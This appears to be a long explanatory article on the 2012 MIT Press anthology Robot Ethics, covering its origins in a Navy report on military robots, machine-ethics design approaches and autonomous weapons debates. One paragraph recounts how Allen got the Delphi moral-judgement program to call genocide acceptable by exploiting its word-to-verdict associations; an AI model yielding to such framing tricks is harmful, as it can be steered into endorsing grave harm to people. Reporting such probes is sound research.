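# Robot Ethics: The Ethical and Social Implications of Robotics (MIT Press, 2012)

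## The book, its origins and its standing in the field

Robot ethics, or roboethics, is the study of the moral and social questions raised by making, using and living with robots. These range from immediate questions, such as who pays when a machine injures someone, to questions about machines that nobody has built, such as whether a robot could have rights. *Robot Ethics: The Ethical and Social Implications of Robotics*, a collection of 22 chapters that Patrick Lin, Keith Abney and George A. Bekey (2012) edited for MIT Press, covers both kinds. It came out in December 2011, though it is dated 2012, and has a reputation as a founding text of the field.

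In the preface, which Lin reproduced in *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press*, the editors explain that anyone who wanted to follow the subject had to piece it together from journals, books, news stories and websites, and that they wanted to put it in one place. They assumed little knowledge of either robotics or ethics, and intended the book for university classes, policymakers, industry and the general public as well as scholars.

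### The eight parts

| Part | Chapters | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | 1–3 | Survey of the issues; trends in robotics; ethical theory |
| 2. Design and programming | 4–6 | Whether machines can be moral; a Buddhist approach; a divine-command approach |
| 3. Military | 7–9 | Killing by remote control and by autonomous machines; fighting among civilians; responsibility |
| 4. Law | 10–12 | Governance of military robots; legal responsibility; privacy |
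| 5. Psychology and sex | 13–15 | One-sided emotional bonds; robot prostitutes; robot lovers |
| 6. Medical and care | 16–18 | Robot caregivers (two chapters); artificial servants |
| 7. Rights and ethics | 19–21 | Whether machines can be people; robots with biological brains; ethical nihilism |
| 8. Epilogue | 22 | Roboethics as a branch of applied ethics |

The editors begin with programming ethics into a robot because that is the intuitive way to control what it does. War comes next because it was perhaps the most prominent and most morally troubling use of robots at the time. Law follows because law and policy can also restrain military robots. Its last topic, privacy, leads to robots in the home, which get physical access to people's houses and, when they resemble humans, emotional access to the people inside. This access raises questions of attachment and sex, which the book covers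 next, followed by care and service and finally the more distant matter of rights. The editors add that readers may start anywhere.

### From a Navy report to a general collection

The project started with work on weapons. All three editors worked at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) in San Luis Obispo. Lin, a philosopher, directs the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, which started there in 2007. Cal Poly's *Early Detection Systems for Technology Ethics* places the group within the university's philosophy department. The group was previously called the Nanoethics Group, according to the *Moral Machines* blog (2009). Abney is a philosopher of science. Bekey (1928–2024), the engineer among them, was an emeritus professor who had founded the robotics laboratory at the University of Southern California.

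Lin, Bekey and Abney's first joint work on robot ethics was *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), a report for the US Office of Naval Research, which funded it. They had some reason to think the matter urgent. Congress had set a target that a third of deep-strike aircraft should be unmanned by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015, yet the Defense Department's roadmap for unmanned systems up to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics". Accidents had already happened. In October 2007, a semi-autonomous cannon used by the South African army malfunctioned, killing nine of the army's soldiers and wounding 14.

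The three authors first made the case for military robots, which do not tire and lack the anger and stress that lead some soldiers to commit war crimes. Following the roboticist Ronald Arkin, they asked only that the robots behave better than human soldiers do, not that they never err. They then worried that nobody might clearly be responsible for an unlawful killing, that an enemy might capture or hack the robots, and that governments might go to war more readily if fewer of their own people would die.

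The report favored letting the research go ahead. It aimed to guide the research, "not to encumber" it, and to prevent a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food. For the book, however, the editors invited contributors who disagreed with them and with each other.

Five of the invited contributors had already helped with the report. The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's press release, *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009), lists Colin Allen, Peter Asaro and Wendell Wallach as consultants, and all three wrote or co-wrote chapters of the book. So did Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow, whom the report thanks for discussions. The report also thanks Arkin, who did not write a chapter. Georgia Tech, his university, lists him as the editor of Intelligent Robotics and Autonomous Agents, the MIT Press series in which the book appeared. He and Bekey had also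 edited a book together in 1997. The proposals that the book's contributors criticise include his design for an ethical military robot.

Parts 2, 3 and 4 of the book also follow the order of the report's main sections, from programming morality through the laws of war to legal responsibility. The report covered relations between humans and robots, effects on society and even robot rights, but only as items in a long survey of issues. The largest change in the book is that sex, care and rights get separate parts.

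*Robot Ethics: Mapping the Issues for a Mechanized World* (Lin, Abney and Bekey 2011), a short paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, appeared between the 2008 report and the book. It is a version of the book's first chapter. In a blog post previewing the paper, Lin listed its three groups of issues as safety and errors, law and ethics, and social impact. The 2008 report has examples of each. The South African cannon belongs under safety and errors, the question of who answers for a robot's unlawful killing under law and ethics, and the love affairs between people and machines that David Levy predicted in a 2007 book under social impact. The groups overlap, since a malfunction that kills someone is a safety problem that soon becomes a legal one.

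### What a robot is, and what "robot ethics" can mean

Bekey wrote the book's second chapter, on trends in the technology. In the report, he and his co-editors had used a definition of a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. It may have a human operator but cannot depend on one for everything. A Predator drone therefore counts to the extent that it makes some decisions itself, such as how to navigate, but a remote-controlled toy car does not. A robot need not travel, so a fixed sentry gun with a swivelling turret also counts.

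The word "thinks" in the definition is awkward because Lin and colleagues glossed it as thinking "in a deliberative, non-mechanical sense", which is a demanding standard. In their history of the field, arguably the first true mobile robots were Elmer and Elsie, two electromechanical "tortoises" from 1950. The tortoises looked for light, steered round obstacles and recharged their own batteries, but they responded to stimuli directly, without any thinking in between. Designers first put a planning layer between the sensors and the motors in Shakey, a Stanford machine of 1969. Read strictly, the definition that Lin and colleagues give therefore excludes their own first example. It works better if "thinks" just means that the machine processes what it senses and determines some of its actions without an operator.

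Robot Ethics uses a deliberately minimal definition of autonomy. A machine is autonomous if, once switched on, it can operate in the real world for extended periods without outside control, at least in some areas of operation. This definition doesn't imply free will or moral responsibility, and much confusion comes from conflating the engineering and philosophical senses of the word.

The "ethics" half of the name is just as slippery. Asaro, in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, a paper that first appeared in 2006, separated three things that people might mean by it:

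- The ethics built into robots. Two people give a robot conflicting orders, and its designers must have given it some way to choose between them.
- The ethics of the people who design and use robots. A driver takes most of the responsibility for using a dangerous machine; with an automated driver, the designers take over that responsibility.
- The ethics of how people treat robots. A sophisticated robot might one day demand rights, and people would have to decide whether they owed it any.

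Asaro thought that a good robot ethic should cover all three, because they share the underlying problem of how to divide responsibility within a system of people and machines. He also placed machines on a scale, rather than sorting them into moral agents, which can act rightly or wrongly and answer for it, and everything else. A machine that selects which of several dying patients gets the last dose of a medicine is making a choice with moral weight, even if it doesn't understand that. Robots with some ethical reasoning built in are further along the scale, followed by robots that learn new ethical lessons. Full moral agents are at the far end, and they might need consciousness or the ability to feel pain.

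He worried most that people would place robots too far along this scale too early, and so escape blame for what they themselves do through robots. He suggested starting from law, because courts already hold corporations responsible without waiting for philosophers to agree on a moral theory.

Asaro's distinction fits the book fairly well. Part 2 is about building ethics into robots, part 7 is largely about what people might owe to robots, and most of the material in between is about human conduct.

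### Was it the first?

MIT Press describes the book as "the first book to bring together prominent scholars and experts" from science and the humanities on robot ethics, and Penguin Random House carries the same description. The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group calls it "the first volume of its kind" on its page *Current and Recent Funded Projects*.

Taken literally, the publisher's claim is false. Two years earlier, Rafael Capurro and Michael Nagenborg had published a collection titled *Ethics and Robotics*. The editors were in a position to know this, since Lin, Bekey and Abney had written one of its chapters, on robots in war. Capurro (2009) also lists Asaro's paper and chapters on health care, emotional machines, arms control and robotic warfare. The contributors included the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the computer scientist Toyoaki Nishida alongside philosophers. A journal had also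 published a special issue on the subject in 2006.

The field already had a name, "roboethics", which the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio had been promoting for years. Łichocki, Kahn and Billard (2011) report in *Bringing Ethics into the Design and Use of Robots* that he dated its beginning from two events, one of them the Fukuoka World Robot Declaration. Their article, a literature survey with more than a hundred references, appeared months before the MIT Press volume. Veruggio co-wrote the book's epilogue with Abney.

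Machine ethics is the narrower project of building machines that follow or reason about moral standards. Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* (2008) argued that such machines are both possible and necessary. According to Wikipedia's article *Machine ethics*, Oxford University Press advertised the book as the first on the challenge of building artificial moral agents. In 2011 Cambridge University Press published *Machine Ethics*, a collection edited by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson that grew out of a 2005 symposium.

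Several of the book's chapters also return to ideas that their authors had already published. Sparrow's chapter on the "Turing triage test" revisits the subject of his 2004 paper, and Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson's chapter on robot caregivers revisits that of their 2010 paper. A later anthology, *Machine Ethics and Robot Ethics*, reprints both papers.

The book can still claim breadth, which has some value. Capurro and Nagenborg's collection had no section on law and no chapter on sex, the machine ethics books dealt mostly with how machines themselves might make moral decisions, and Łichocki and colleagues chose not to discuss robot rights. Lin, Abney and Bekey covered all these subjects in one volume, with an introduction for beginners. "Founding text" seems too strong, though, because the book brought together a field that other people had started, and its own preface traces the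 literature back for decades.

### Reception

Reviewers mostly valued *Robot Ethics* for bringing this material together. *Nature* reviewed it in January 2012, within weeks of its release. In a notice that accompanies the 2014 paperback, *Choice*, a review magazine for academic libraries, called the book an "excellent primer", suitable for undergraduates and useful to roboticists.

The fullest review appeared in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews in June 2012. The reviewers found many key participants in the debate among the contributors and thought the papers benefited from the book's clear organisation. But they found part 4, on law, "disjointed" and "a little watered down". They liked its three chapters individually, but the part jumps from governing military robots to general legal concepts and then to privacy, with too little room for any of them. The criticism is fair. Part 4 has this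 problem because the editors used it to link the book's earlier discussion of war to its later discussion of robots in the home.

Many contributors to the collection touch on the question of when a machine becomes a moral agent, but the same reviewers thought none of them properly answered it. They hoped an answer would make responsibility and rights easier to settle, though they conceded that reaching one would first require a position on most of those other issues.

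The evidence of the book's use since then is patchier than its reputation would suggest. The Online Ethics Center, a teaching resource, lists it among its subject overviews on robot ethics. *Unit 9 Robot Ethics*, a language-learning unit for robotics students, uses the publisher's promotional description as its reading text, so those students read the "first book" claim before any of the chapters. The earlier report, *Autonomous Military Robotics*, had been downloaded 24,336 times from Cal Poly's online repository by March 2026. Those downloads show lasting interest in a free document about weapons, but they are weak evidence of the book's influence.

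### Successors

Lin and Abney published a sequel, *Robot Ethics 2.0: From Autonomous Cars to Artificial Intelligence*, with Oxford University Press in September 2017. Ryan Jenkins, a colleague at Cal Poly, replaced Bekey as the third editor. The subtitle reflects the biggest change. Military robots had received much of the attention before, but the new book took self-driving cars as its leading case because, according to the publisher, they cut across issues "from liability to psychology to trust". The 2012 volume has no chapter on cars, although the editors had anticipated them. In the 2008 report, they described the driverless vehicle races sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency and asked whether a driverless train should switch tracks to kill one person instead of five.

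The editors of the second book also looked for authors beyond "the usual suspects", arguing that robot ethics was no longer limited to a handful of scholars. The first book had already drawn on a wider group than that phrase suggests. Only eight of its 27 authors, including the three editors, had written the Navy report or helped with it.

MIT Press has since published another *Robot Ethics* (2022), a single-author guide by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. It covers topics from industrial robots to companion robots and self-driving cars, and came out in Spanish, Chinese and Japanese in 2024. The field's scope has also changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers robots and AI in a single entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, with separate discussions of biased systems and of systems whose workings people cannot inspect. Neither topic has a chapter in the 2012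 collection, whose editors focused on machines with bodies.

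## Whether ethics can be built into a robot

Programming ethics into a robot requires first saying what ethics is and what sort of being can have it. Abney addresses these questions in chapter 3, "Robotics, Ethical Theory, and Metaethics: A Guide for the Perplexed", which comes just before the part of the book on programming. He discusses what moral personhood requires and what that implies for robots, then closes with how to combine robots and ethics.

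Metaethics is the study of what morality is, including whether moral claims can be true and what makes something a moral agent. Normative ethics is about how to act. *Artificial Moral Agents*, an overview of machine ethics, applies this distinction to machines. Whether an artificial system can be a moral agent is a metaethical question, and whether it should follow utilitarian principles is a normative one.

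Engineers can't easily skip metaethics. Frank and Klincewicz point out in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* that it is unclear what it would mean to build a machine that makes moral judgements. If a moral judgement expresses a feeling, as some philosophers hold, a machine without feelings can't make one, however sensible its verdicts are. That obstacle disappears if a moral judgement is instead a belief about some fact.

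### Theories made for people

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) notes that the main ethical theories assume a human will do the reasoning. They may not work when a machine does it.

Utilitarianism requires the act that produces the most well-being overall. The consequences of any act are practically endless, so although a computer seems well suited to this kind of sum, a robot has to stop counting somewhere. Such a robot is possible, and Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* describes one that judges possible actions by their consequences. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper agreed that people could call it ethical, though only in a limited sense.

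Kantian ethics requires people to act only on principles that everyone could rationally follow. Erica Neely, in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), thinks this suits machines particularly well because Kant meant his theory for all rational beings and based it on reason alone. Virtue ethics is about character, so a robot built on it would need the right tendencies to react and would rely less on explicit calculation. Stenseke proposes such a framework in *How to build nice robots* (2025).

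Moral personhood is a harder requirement, and no robot in 2012 came close to meeting it. "Person" can mean a being that matters morally for its own sake or a moral agent responsible for its actions, and philosophers often mean both. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they usually associate personhood with free will and consciousness.

Some philosophers require less of an agent. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) defines a rational agent as, roughly, one that can consider whether its beliefs and actions are justified and adopt principles as rules of conduct. Whether this requires consciousness is a separate question. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) argues that agency doesn't require emotions. If a household robot can give reasons for what it does, and those reasons explain its behaviour, its owner can rationally treat it as an agent. The second condition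 matters most, because a machine could give an excellent reason for washing the dishes first that had nothing to do with why it did so. Its owner would need some way to see its actual reasons.

### The case for moral machines

Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach think that engineers need not wait for an answer about personhood. Their chapter 4 summarises *Moral Machines*, and an earlier article that they wrote with a colleague gives the argument in its simplest form. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, reason roughly as follows:

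1. Robots and software increasingly act without a person overseeing each decision.
2. Their designers can't foresee everything they will do. Hundreds of engineers at different companies may build the parts of one machine, and possibly none of them understands how the whole will respond to a new situation.
3. Some of those unforeseen situations will involve possible harm to people.
4. The machine itself therefore has to recognise possible harms and take them into account when it chooses what to do.

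Allen and Wallach use the term "functional morality" for a machine's ability to assess and respond to moral considerations, whether or not the machine is conscious. Allen and colleagues compare a robot that unknowingly hurts someone with a toaster that catches fire. We need not blame the robot any more than we blame the toaster, but the person is still hurt.

The first step is the weakest, because people choose how much autonomy to give a machine. An earlier review of *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates this with lifts. A lift is in effect a driverless train, but it needs no rule for whom to run over, because its shaft keeps people off the track. Surgical robots likewise do delicate work under a surgeon's direct control. Wallach and Allen's example was the US power blackout of 2003, when automatic systems shut down power plants too quickly for people to intervene.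 Their argument is convincing for cases like that, but it doesn't establish a need for moral machines where a barrier or a human operator would be enough.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

A top-down design starts from an explicit moral theory or set of rules. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, for example, wrote a logic program for trolley cases, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Their program applies the principle of double effect, which sometimes permits harm as a side effect of doing good but not as the means. It can therefore allow diverting the trolley but forbid pushing a bystander in front of it. The program can also give reasons that people understand. The same reviewer thought that this undercut Wallach and Allen's conclusion that top-down theories were computationally unworkable for real-time decisions. It undercuts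 that conclusion only partly, because trolley cases come with the relevant facts already picked out. Arkin's design for military robots narrows the task in another way, by using the rules of war instead of a general theory.

A bottom-up design learns from examples of human judgement or behaviour. Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from a large collection of moral judgements and gave verdicts on situations that users typed in. In the Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines?*, Allen recalls that it rated mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as wrong, but rated genocide as acceptable if the user specified that it would save enough people. He also got it to rate releasing a system like itself as unacceptable. Delphi had learned which words tend to go with which verdicts, and users could exploit that.

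Allen and Wallach favored a hybrid approach. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, for example, used one in medical ethics. They took a standard list of duties from ethical theory and had a program infer, from experts' judgements about particular cases, how much each duty weighs when they conflict. Allen, in *The Future of Moral Machines*, found the approach interesting but doubted its notion of moral expertise and thought it represented the dilemmas in too little detail.

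People may work in a similar way. In an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Allen said that moral agents must be disposed to react acceptably, because they never have time to compute every consequence. Reflection afterwards corrects these dispositions, with help from feelings such as shame and regret.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy told Allen that principles were the wrong place to start. Dancy argued that no general rule settles whether someone has been negligent, yet competent people can tell case by case, and a machine would need the same kind of judgement. Allen mostly agreed, but he wanted to keep principles as rules of thumb. He compared the problem to the board game Go, which programs then played only at an advanced amateur level. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players by combining learned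 judgement with explicit search, which is encouraging for machines that would combine moral judgement with rules. But a Go program's learning can be checked by whether it wins, and there is no comparable score for morality.

Developers of AI models have since also combined written principles with training. In May 2024 OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which set out general objectives and firm rules for how its models should behave. The same year, it trained models to reason over written safety specifications before they answer, a method it called deliberative alignment. This resembles a hybrid design, since people write the specification and the models learn through training how to apply it. But a company's specification describes how its product should behave, while Allen and Wallach were mainly concerned with a machine's own sensitivity to moral considerations.

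### Contradiction or abdication?

The subtitle of Allen and Wallach's chapter, "Contradiction in Terms or Abdication of Human Responsibility?", names two objections to their project.

Allen and Wallach argue that the engineering task is the same whether or not "moral machine" is a contradiction. The supposed contradiction is that machines only do what people tell them to, whereas morality is for beings that are free to do wrong. They say people need advanced robots to act as much like moral agents as possible, and a system that ranks its options by moral criteria is better than one that ignores them. This seems right as far as it goes, but "moral" then describes only the machine's behavior and leaves open whether the machine is a moral agent.

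The other objection is that calling a machine a moral agent lets its makers escape responsibility. In the passage of *Moral Machines* that Allen reproduces, he and Wallach reply that a person who hires a contract killer can't escape blame by saying that the killer should have had better ethics. The comparison isn't very good, because the client wants the victim dead, whereas a designer may be horrified by what a robot does. Allen and Wallach's own case for moral machines depends on designers being unable to predict what their machines will do. They also expected companies to promote some independent legal status for their machines to limit their own liability, which is what the objectors fear.

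Critics also said that *Moral Machines* had encouraged the illusion of a technological fix for the dangers of AI. Allen and Wallach pleaded "guilty as charged", according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They wrote that they should have thought more about the settings in which robots operate, and about people's responsibility for designing those settings. This is close to the point about lifts, and it leaves them with the more modest conclusion that giving a robot moral sensitivity is one safety measure among several.

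Pritchard (2012), in *Moral Machines?*, asks how a partly developed moral agent would mature. People give children responsibility gradually as they grow up, and *Moral Machines* has no comparable account of a robot's moral education. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that the project misunderstands ethics, because a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, not just for anyone in a similar situation. If so, a machine can't solve someone's dilemma by computing an answer from a description of the case. It could still avoid running people over, which is closer to the aim of functional morality. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, consider the arguments on both sides and conclude that there are strong reasons to keep building such machines responsibly.

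### Ethics by proof

In chapter 6, Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor present an extreme form of the top-down approach. They use a logic called LRT\* to formalise a divine-command ethic, in which acts are obligatory because God commands them. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they intended the logic as a way to keep a lethal robot's conduct ethical by reference to "perceived divine commands".

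In LRT\*, a system of natural deduction, a reasoner starts with premises and applies fixed rules one line at a time, so that a person or a computer can check each step. The derivation below works in a similar way, but it is much simplified and does not use LRT\* itself. C(p) means that God commands p, O(p) that p is obligatory, and F(p) that p is forbidden; k stands for "the robot kills the prisoner".

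1. C(not-k). Premise: God commands that the robot not kill the prisoner.
2. If C(p), then O(p). Premise: whatever God commands is obligatory.
3. O(not-k). From 1 and 2.
4. If O(not-p), then F(p). Definition: an act is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory.
5. F(k). From 3 and 4.

A controller that finds this proof blocks the killing. To license an act, it would look for a proof that the act is permitted. The designers also have to decide what the controller does when it finds no proof either way. They could let the robot do anything not provably forbidden, but it would then sometimes act in cases its ethical code doesn't cover. Allowing only what is provably permitted is clearly safer when the act is killing, though the robot will sometimes fail to help when it should.

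A valid proof guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true, so if someone enters a false command as a premise, the logic can rigorously derive a duty to do something terrible. Conflicting commands also cause a problem, because in standard logic a contradiction lets a reasoner prove anything. The word "perceived" in Bringsjord and Taylor's description matters too, because someone has to decide which commands are God's, and believers disagree about that.

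The robot's senses are another source of error. A rule against killing prisoners does not protect a prisoner whom the robot mistakes for an armed attacker. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* notes that when perception is faulty, the ethical reasoner receives the wrong inputs and the robot may behave unethically. A proof does provide a record, so investigators could see which premise was false after a disaster, which is much harder with a system like Delphi.

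### Robots that could suffer

In chapter 5, James Hughes asks what Buddhism can contribute. He proposes starting with a self that craves things and moving through compassion and ethical wisdom to self-transcendence. Since craving leads to suffering in Buddhist teaching, he has to ask whether it would be right to create a being that suffers. In IEET's *Buddhism and Robot Ethics* (2015), a discussion of the chapter, Hughes holds that it would be wrong to create self-aware machine minds geared only to satisfying human needs. Buddhistdoor's *The Dharmic Conundrum of AI* takes from him the ideal of a machine that shares "intersubjective empathy" with people. The proposal is quite general, as the book's reviewers complained, and depends on conscious machines that may be a long way off. But it does raise a problem that Allen and Wallach's mindless machines avoid. If moral understanding requires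 the ability to suffer, then building it into a robot could wrong the robot.

### Beavers's worry

Anthony Beavers thinks the mindless machines have a drawback too, and that people would suffer from it. He begins chapter 21, *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, with Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Beavers believes this more or less happened, because people came to understand thinking as computation. He worries that the meaning of "moral" will change in the same way.

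The test that would bring this about is the Moral Turing Test, which Allen and two other colleagues proposed in 2000. A judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant acts, one by a person and one by a machine, without any clues to which is which. If the judge picks out the machine more often than chance would allow, it fails. The test has an obvious oddity, which is that a machine could fail by behaving noticeably better than people do. What bothers Beavers is that it looks only at behaviour. His argument goes roughly like this:

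1. Robots need morals, and engineers can only give them morals that a computer can implement.
2. Kantian ethics and utilitarianism resist implementation, partly because a machine can't easily tell which of the endless facts about a situation matter morally.
3. Machine ethics therefore turns to hybrid and virtue-based designs, and judges them by what the machine does.
4. A machine with no inner life could pass. If it then counts as moral, a conscience may be one way of being moral, but morality doesn't require it.
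5. Guilt and other inner sanctions then become inessential, and being responsible for a harm comes to mean only having caused it.

Beavers calls the result ethical nihilism, because it would eliminate what most people understand by morality. In his review of *Moral Machines*, he had pointed out that a toaster that burns down a house is responsible for the fire in some weak sense, but is defective rather than immoral. Under Step 5, people would be responsible only in that same weak sense.

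The best reply is to reject step 4. A legal commentator in the online forum where Allen debated Dancy distinguished between judging acts and judging agents. One can say that a robot soldier did something bad by using disproportionate force and still think it meaningless to blame the robot. Dancy's contribution also supports this distinction. Wise people regret the duties they had to neglect. A machine can choose well without regret, but it doesn't follow that a person who never felt any would be just as good.

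Beavers could answer that people will forget this distinction, as they forgot that thinking used to involve more than computation. But his example is less worrying than he suggests. He says his phone is smart, but he doesn't consider it thoughtful, insightful or wise. The meaning of "smart" changed, and he still had the other words. "Conscience" and "guilt" could likewise keep their meanings, even if people started calling well-behaved robots moral. His argument works better as a warning about careless language than as a proof that machine ethics leads to nihilism.

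### When does a machine become a moral agent?

Veruggio and Abney ask whether ethics can be built into a robot in the epilogue, chapter 22. An engineer who wants a robot to avoid hurting people can proceed without an answer, as Allen and Wallach say, but someone who wants to blame the robot needs one. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) argues that if people think of AI as a humanlike agent, the ideal becomes a simulator of a perfectly ethical human, and nobody can hold a simulator accountable. Passing a test of good behaviour wouldn't make the machine accountable or settle whether it matters for its own sake. Sparrow proposes a separate test for the latter in chapter 19.

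The philosopher James Moor described four kinds of ethical agent, whereas the question assumes a single point at which a machine becomes ethical. Some machines only have ethical effects, such as robot jockeys, and some have safety designed into them, such as a good autopilot. Explicit ethical agents reason about what is right, and full ethical agents can also justify their judgements, as an average adult can. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, published in Philosophy Now, Moor argues for concentrating on explicit agents because they are sophisticated enough to matter but not so sophisticated that they might never exist.

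The reviewer who brought up lifts suggested dogs as a model for robots for the foreseeable future. An owner can trust a dog to follow some rules despite some temptations, but is still responsible for what it does. Robots could become much more trustworthy in this sense before anyone had to decide whether they were moral agents, and until then their owners would be responsible for them.

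## Military robots, responsibility and the law

It is hardest to keep people responsible for their robots in war, where a robot may kill on purpose while the people who sent it are thousands of miles away. The book's main case against armed robots is chapter 7, Sharkey's *Killing Made Easy*. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, makes several arguments in it that are easier to assess separately:

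- Killing gets easier as the distance between soldier and target grows.
- A robot can't tell civilians from combatants.
- A robot can't judge whether civilian deaths are proportionate to a military gain.
- Nobody can hold a robot accountable.
- Governments will start wars more readily if fewer of their own soldiers die.

The arguments about distance and about starting wars apply equally to drones that a person flies. The other three mainly concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each one.

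### Distance and cheap wars

Sharkey infers, mostly from historical evidence, that many soldiers resist killing people they can see, and that distance weakens both this resistance and the fear of dying. He cites the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed that only 15 to 20 percent of American riflemen in the Second World War were able or willing to fire. He also cites the battle of Wissembourg in 1870, where French troops fired 48,000 rounds at Germans crossing open fields and hit 404 of them.

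Sharkey concedes that critics have attacked Marshall's methods. Low hit rates are also weak evidence that soldiers are reluctant to kill, since frightened soldiers miss for other reasons. Drone crews in Nevada could kill people in Afghanistan and go home for dinner, but Sharkey mentions reports that this caused a new kind of battle stress, so distance evidently didn't make killing easy for all of them. An autonomous weapon would remove people further from the killing than a drone does, because no one would have to choose who dies.

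Military robots were spreading quickly when Sharkey wrote. US forces had 150 on the ground in 2004, and later estimates ranged from 6,000 to 12,000. Brookings' *Military Robots and the Laws of War* gives the higher figure for Iraq at the end of 2008. Most of these robots dealt with bombs or searched dangerous places, and Sharkey grants that they saved many soldiers' lives. But one US unit loaded mines onto its MARCbots, small inspection robots that look like toy trucks, and used them to blow up insurgents hiding in alleys. Three purpose-built armed robots called SWORDS went to Iraq in 2007 but apparently never fired in action. One explanation was that a gun had started to move when it shouldn't have.

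Sharkey argues that robots could make wars easier to start because voters would see fewer coffins coming home, a sight that has restrained American governments since Vietnam. This is plausible, but the same reasoning applies to body armor, and few people would take armor away from soldiers to keep their government cautious. Two of his related worries are more specific to robots. Other countries will copy them, perhaps with fewer safeguards, and enemies who can't reach any soldiers may attack civilians instead.

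### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. A person in the loop decides whether to make each attack. A person on the loop watches the machine carry out its own decisions and can stop it. With people out of the loop, the machine finds and destroys targets without human intervention.

All armed drones at the time had a person in the loop. Sharkey adds that operators sometimes had very little time to veto an attack, which in practice is close to being on the loop. A 2009 US Air Force plan expected operators to move onto the loop as machines came to react in millionths of a second. Another practical reason for more autonomy was that one soldier can't steer several robots at once.

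Some weapons were already more autonomous. The Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, has an automatic mode in which it detects, tracks and fires without an operator. Hellström, in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, points out that it can do this only within a "kill box" that civilians may not enter. This restriction nearly removes the problem of telling civilians from combatants.

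Cases like this limit what Sharkey's arguments can show. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, notes that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers missile defences that navies have used for decades. Sharkey's arguments are stronger for robots that roam among civilians. He compares them to the BLU-108, a bomb whose warheads detect hot objects of a certain height and would destroy a bus as easily as a tank. The BLU-108 can only do this within about 820 feet, whereas a mobile robot can keep moving until its fuel or battery runs out.

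### Telling civilians from combatants

Discrimination is the rule that armed forces may attack only combatants and military objects. Sharkey thinks that to follow this rule, a robot would need a definition of a civilian and adequate senses. A programmer can write "if civilian, do not shoot", but this is useless unless the computer can work out who is a civilian. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as anyone who isn't a combatant. Even with a better definition, a robot with cameras and lasers might only be able to detect that something was human. Sharkey's examples of difficult cases are children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead.

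The argument from definitions is weaker than it looks, because programs can learn to classify things from examples without a written definition. Under the protocol, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. A programmer could turn this into a rule to hold fire below a certain level of confidence, but somebody would have to choose the level, and the program could still misclassify people above it.

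Sharkey's claims about sensors are out of date. In 2012 he wrote that face recognition systems worked badly on moving people, and that British teenagers evaded surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. Software can now pick out people and vehicles in live video, and increasingly autonomous weapons have been widely used in the war in Ukraine. But a clearer picture of a boy with a rifle doesn't show whether he intends to use it.

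Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello take up this problem of intent in chapter 8. Insurgents often don't wear uniforms, so soldiers have to infer people's beliefs and intentions from how they behave. Such judgements are *isotropic*, meaning that any piece of knowledge might be relevant. Suppose a man is digging beside a road at night. He may be burying a bomb, but a soldier who knows that the local canal only runs after dark will realise that he may be watering his crops. No programmer could list every such fact in advance, and a robot can't go through everything it knows before each decision. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* argues that even a simple ethical rule in a simple setting requires a robot to infer what people believe and intend.

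Isotropy doesn't prove that machines will fail, since people face the same problem and usually cope. Language models have also made the problem less daunting, because they can apply a great deal of everyday knowledge that nobody selected for the task. Whether any machine does this reliably enough to decide whom to kill is a separate question, and much harder to test.

Wood replies to the discrimination argument on legal grounds, citing Sharkey as well as Guarini and Bello. He argues that the rule governs how commanders use weapons and doesn't require each weapon to recognise civilians. This is right but incomplete. An artillery shell can't recognise anyone, but the officer who fires it has already picked the target. If a robot picks the target, the officer needs good grounds for trusting its choice in that particular place. Wood accepts that the law also protects enemies who are surrendering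 or too badly wounded to fight, and that attackers, human or machine, must be able to respond to a surrender.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, whose design Sharkey criticises, begins with how badly people behave in war. Around the time of *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he hypothesised that intelligent robots can behave more ethically on the battlefield than people currently do.

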